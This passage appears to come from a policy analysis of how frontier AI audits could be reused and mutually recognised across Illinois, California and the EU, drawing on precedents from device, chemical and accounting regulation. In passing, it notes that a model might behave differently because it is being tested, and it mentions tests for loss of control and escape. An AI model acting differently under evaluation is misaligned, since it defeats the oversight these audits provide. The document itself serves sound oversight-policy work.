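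A recent law on carbon emissions suggests that the EU may be reluctant to rely on foreign accreditation of AI auditors. Since January 2026, importers of products such as steel and cement have had to pay for the carbon emitted in making them, and an independent verifier must check the figures. According to European co-operation for Accreditation, a verifier outside Europe needs accreditation from a European accreditor. Accreditation from its own country is not enough, even though the worldwide arrangement already covers a related service, the verification of products' carbon footprints. If the EU wants its own accreditors to approve those who check a steelworks' emissions, it will probably want at least as much control over auditors of catastrophic risk.

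### What has worked in other industries

Four arrangements outside AI show how much countries have been willing to accept from one another.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement | About 30 countries, roughly half of which issue certificates | Security certificates for IT products |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States; the EU only observes | One audit report on a manufacturer |
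| OECD mutual acceptance of data | OECD members and several others, including Brazil, India and South Africa | Safety data on chemicals |
| PCAOB inspections abroad | The United States and the home countries of foreign audit firms | Access to audit files |

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates a product such as a firewall, a national body certifies the result, and the other member countries accept the certificate. Evaluations have seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, and members used to accept certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for products evaluated against a security profile that several countries had written together. A country that wants more assurance can demand its own evaluation.

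A similar cap for AI could require countries to accept AAL-1 findings but let them order deeper audits themselves. That would be safe but would save little, since AAL-1 is the cheapest level. The shared profiles are better to copy. If several governments specified exactly how to test hacking ability, including how to score cheating, they could accept each other's results on that test even as part of a deeper audit.

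Work remains after the specification is written. The EU now has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Even after decades of practice in this field, accreditors still needed a more consistent approach to the laboratories, including the scope of their accreditation, so European co-operation for Accreditation held a workshop in April 2026.

The medical device programme comes closest to what frontier AI needs. Its five regulators jointly approve and supervise private audit organisations. One audit covers both the international quality standard for device makers and the specific rules of each country where the manufacturer sells. Auditors grade faults on a common scale and must report the most serious ones to the regulators within five working days.

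Each regulator then decides how to use the report. Canada has required this audit since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of routine inspections, but still sends its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. The countries can therefore share an audit without agreeing on every rule or giving up their own powers.

OECD members agreed in 1981 to accept each other's chemical safety data if the tests followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. They can still ban a chemical after accepting the data. Governments inspect the testing laboratories and evaluate one another's inspection programmes. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €300 million a year.

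Such guidelines take years to write, and an AI model, unlike a chemical, might behave differently because it is being tested. Governments could still adopt the laboratory principles, which require a study plan, complete records and an independent quality check, long before they agree on a permanent set of AI tests.

A 2002 US law requires foreign firms that audit the accounts of US-listed companies to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and submit to inspection. China refused to give the board full access to its auditors' files for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect for three years in a row, and later shortened the period to two years.

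In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement that let the board choose the firms and files, read complete work papers and interview staff. The board sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for about nine weeks, where they examined eight audits by two large firms and found serious deficiencies in seven. Eight audits are too few to estimate how common bad audits were, but the result gives regulators reason to be wary of an audit that no outsider has inspected. China opened the files only when its companies stood to lose access to American investors. Few jurisdictions have that much influence over the developers of frontier AI.

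### California's provision for reusing audits

SB 813 includes a limited form of recognition. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to minimise duplicate obligations "to the extent practicable", including by allowing the use of reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. But the earlier work must also satisfy the Act's own requirements, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation. An audit that meets only some of those requirements does not count until the missing work is done.

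Mondaq concludes that reusing an earlier audit requires a gap analysis, although the Act does not mention one. The auditor would mark each Californian requirement as met by the earlier audit, met but out of date, or missing, and then do only the outstanding work. Mondaq's examples of audits that might qualify include those based on ISO/IEC 42001 and on SOC 2, a format that American accountants use to report on a company's security and related controls. Either audit would leave many items missing for a frontier developer, since neither standard requires tests of dangerous abilities.

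The provision may also be narrower than it looks. It concerns the requirements of one section of the Act, which is mostly about how the agency designates IVOs. It could first be used in practice to let applicants submit earlier audits as proof of competence. Developers care more about whether a court would accept that an audit from elsewhere followed a standard identified under the Act. That depends on the criteria the agency must publish by May 2027.

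BSA, a software industry association, told legislators that a framework specific to California was premature. Its members would benefit from fewer audits, but the objection has some merit, because each state that writes its own criteria adds another gap analysis. California could reduce this extra work by adopting criteria that other states and countries already use, and the Act directs the agency to align with existing audit standards where practicable.

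### One audit for Illinois, California and the EU

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in March 2029, when all the relevant rules will apply. It wants one audit firm to do everything that Illinois, California and the EU might ask for.

Illinois requires a signed annual report on whether the company complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks. California requires no audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers there only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer still orders an audit of its compliance with SB 53, because that might help it in court. In the EU, the Code calls for an outside evaluation of the new model before release.

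| Evidence | Illinois | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and records on how the company manages risk | Needed | Carries over from Illinois | Useful background |
| Protection of the model's weights | Needed | Carries over from Illinois | Carries over if nothing has changed |
| Tests of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control | Carry over from the EU evaluation | Carry over from the EU evaluation | Needed before release |
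| Tests of harmful manipulation | Not needed | Not needed | Must be added |
| Auditor's conclusion | On compliance with the Illinois Act | On compliance with SB 53 | On the risks of the new model |
| Auditor's status | Demonstrated competence | State registration | Qualified under the Code |

The auditors have to test the model first, because the EU evaluation must finish before the March release. They can use the same transcripts for the two American reports in the autumn, provided the developer has not changed the model or its safeguards in a way that makes the findings lapse. An audit from the previous autumn would be much less useful to the EU, because the new model might not have existed at the time of the tests.

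The middle staffing case gives an idea of the savings. It allows 24 person-months for a company audit and six for an event such as a release. Assume that 20 of the 24 produce evidence both states can use, that each state needs another four for its own criteria and report, and that four of the six months of EU work are tests the states can reuse.

Three separate engagements would take 24 + 24 + 6 = 54 person-months. Combining them would take 20 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 30, which saves $1.2 million at $50,000 per person-month. Separate engagements for Illinois and the EU alone would also take 30 person-months, so the developer in effect gets the voluntary Californian audit at no extra cost.

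### What blocks reuse

Criteria differ even where the evidence is the same. Under the Illinois Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes: a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as a model changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. An EU evaluation therefore has to cover manipulation, much of which an Illinois auditor can leave out.

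A company can pass an Illinois audit by complying fully with its own weak framework, whereas the Code requires an assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An Illinois report should therefore never count as proof that a model is safe enough for Europe.

Illinois accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own. If state officials designate federal rules as equivalent, a developer that declares that it intends to rely on them complies with Illinois law to the extent that it meets them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that, unlike California and New York, Illinois also requires the federal rules to include third-party audits at least as rigorous as its own. The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act might qualify if Congress passed the Act. A Californian or European audit can't qualify, however good it is, although the Illinois auditor can use evidence from one.

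Secrecy is a harder problem. Under the Illinois Act, a developer can forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, while California requires registered auditors to keep their records for ten years. If the developer uses all its rights in Illinois, the auditor will have too little evidence to support a second report elsewhere and may be unable to keep the records California requires.

The auditor and developer could agree to store a sealed copy of the evidence at the developer's premises. The auditor would take away only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would protect the evidence from tampering, but California's agency would have to decide whether the arrangement satisfied the rule on records.

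European officials could not get the full report from their counterparts in Illinois, because the Act entitles the state's agency and attorney general only to a redacted version, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. The audit contract should therefore specify which regulators may read the full report and where. Developers will object to a long list, since they already restrict what a handful of evaluators can see.

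Security clearance requirements can prevent one jurisdiction from reusing another's audit at all. Suppose the biological tests use classified American information about pathogens. A specialist with a clearance can grade the answers and sign a conclusion, but European officials can't read the questions. They could accept an unclassified summary and trust the conclusion without seeing the data, or they could run their own test with their own specialists. If the result might decide whether the model goes on sale, they should run their own test, even though specialists are scarce and this duplicates their work.

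### How far governments have cooperated

The most practical cooperation so far has been among government institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that describes its work better.

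By the middle of 2025 the members had run three joint exercises. The first, a pilot in 2024, tested one of Meta's Llama models on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. The second checked two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. It found that the safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and that people still had to check the grades when one AI model marked another's answers. The third tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

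The exercises were mainly meant to improve the methods. They also prepare institutes to recognise each other's test data, because two institutes can't rely on each other's results until they know why those results differ. But none of the members agreed to accept another's findings. The first two exercises also used only models with public weights, which every institute could run itself. The third included some closed models, but a developer is unlikely to send copies of its best unreleased model to ten governments. The British and American institutes came closer to sharing the testing of unreleased models when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

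Political leaders addressed independent evaluation in a joint statement published on 21 September 2026 in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it when it was published. Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, later reported support from nearly 30 countries.

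The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
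- Members of the United Nations should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The second request could lead to mutual recognition, since small countries will rarely be able to audit a frontier developer themselves. But the statement does not mention recognition, and it leaves open who counts as a qualified evaluator and how much access is enough. It is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Most of the companies that the signatories want evaluated are based in the United States and China.

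A smaller group of jurisdictions could still start. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States had its own. He is probably right about a binding arrangement, because the signatories can't make an American developer open its files to auditors unless they threaten its sales. But they could agree on a common test and report format, much as five regulators did for medical devices, even if the US federal government didn't take part.

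More promises followed in Paris on 9 November, when governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), which draws on Agence France-Presse.

### What recognition saves and what it risks

If five jurisdictions each required their own annual audit of ten developers, and each audit took 24 person-months, the audits would take 1,200 person-months a year. If instead, as in the American example, 20 person-months of work on each developer could serve all five jurisdictions and each added four of its own, the total would fall to 400. With staff spending 60% of their time on engagements, that would free about 111 people, or three times METR's present staff. Because frontier AI has few auditors, the case for sharing evidence is stronger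 there than in industries with plenty of them.

The drawback of recognition is that fewer people check a system independently. If an audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, three fully independent audits would all miss it only 0.8% of the time, while three countries relying on one audit would miss it 20% of the time. Real audits are less independent than this, because evaluators use similar methods and often know one another. A second audit is still valuable, but countries that recognise each other's audits can easily go without one.

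A worse danger is that firms seek the laxest accreditor. Suppose 20 accreditors join an arrangement, and 19 of them require a laboratory to find 16 of 20 planted flaws in a model. A weak laboratory, with a 60% chance of finding each flaw, has a 5% chance of passing. If the remaining accreditor requires only 10 flaws, the same laboratory has an 87% chance of passing and can then work in all 20 countries. Developers that want a lenient audit could choose a laboratory approved by that accreditor.

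Peer evaluation should catch such an accreditor, but the visits are years apart, and the evaluators come from bodies that will be evaluated in turn. European law adds a stronger barrier. Each country has one national accreditor, and an auditor must normally apply to the one in its own country. The carbon rules follow this approach for verifiers inside the EU, but verifiers elsewhere can apply to any European accreditor that offers the service. European accreditors are writing common requirements for this work, which should reduce the benefit of shopping around. The United States has several accreditors that compete for clients, so a home-country rule would not by itself prevent shopping there.

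For frontier AI, all accreditors in an arrangement should use the same reference models and pass marks, and publish how many laboratories each accreditor passes. An accreditor that passed nearly every laboratory would then stand out within a year. Countries could start by accepting one another's test data on those terms and drawing their own conclusions from it. Each country should also keep the right to read any file it relies on, repeat part of the work, and stop accepting an auditor's results while it investigates.
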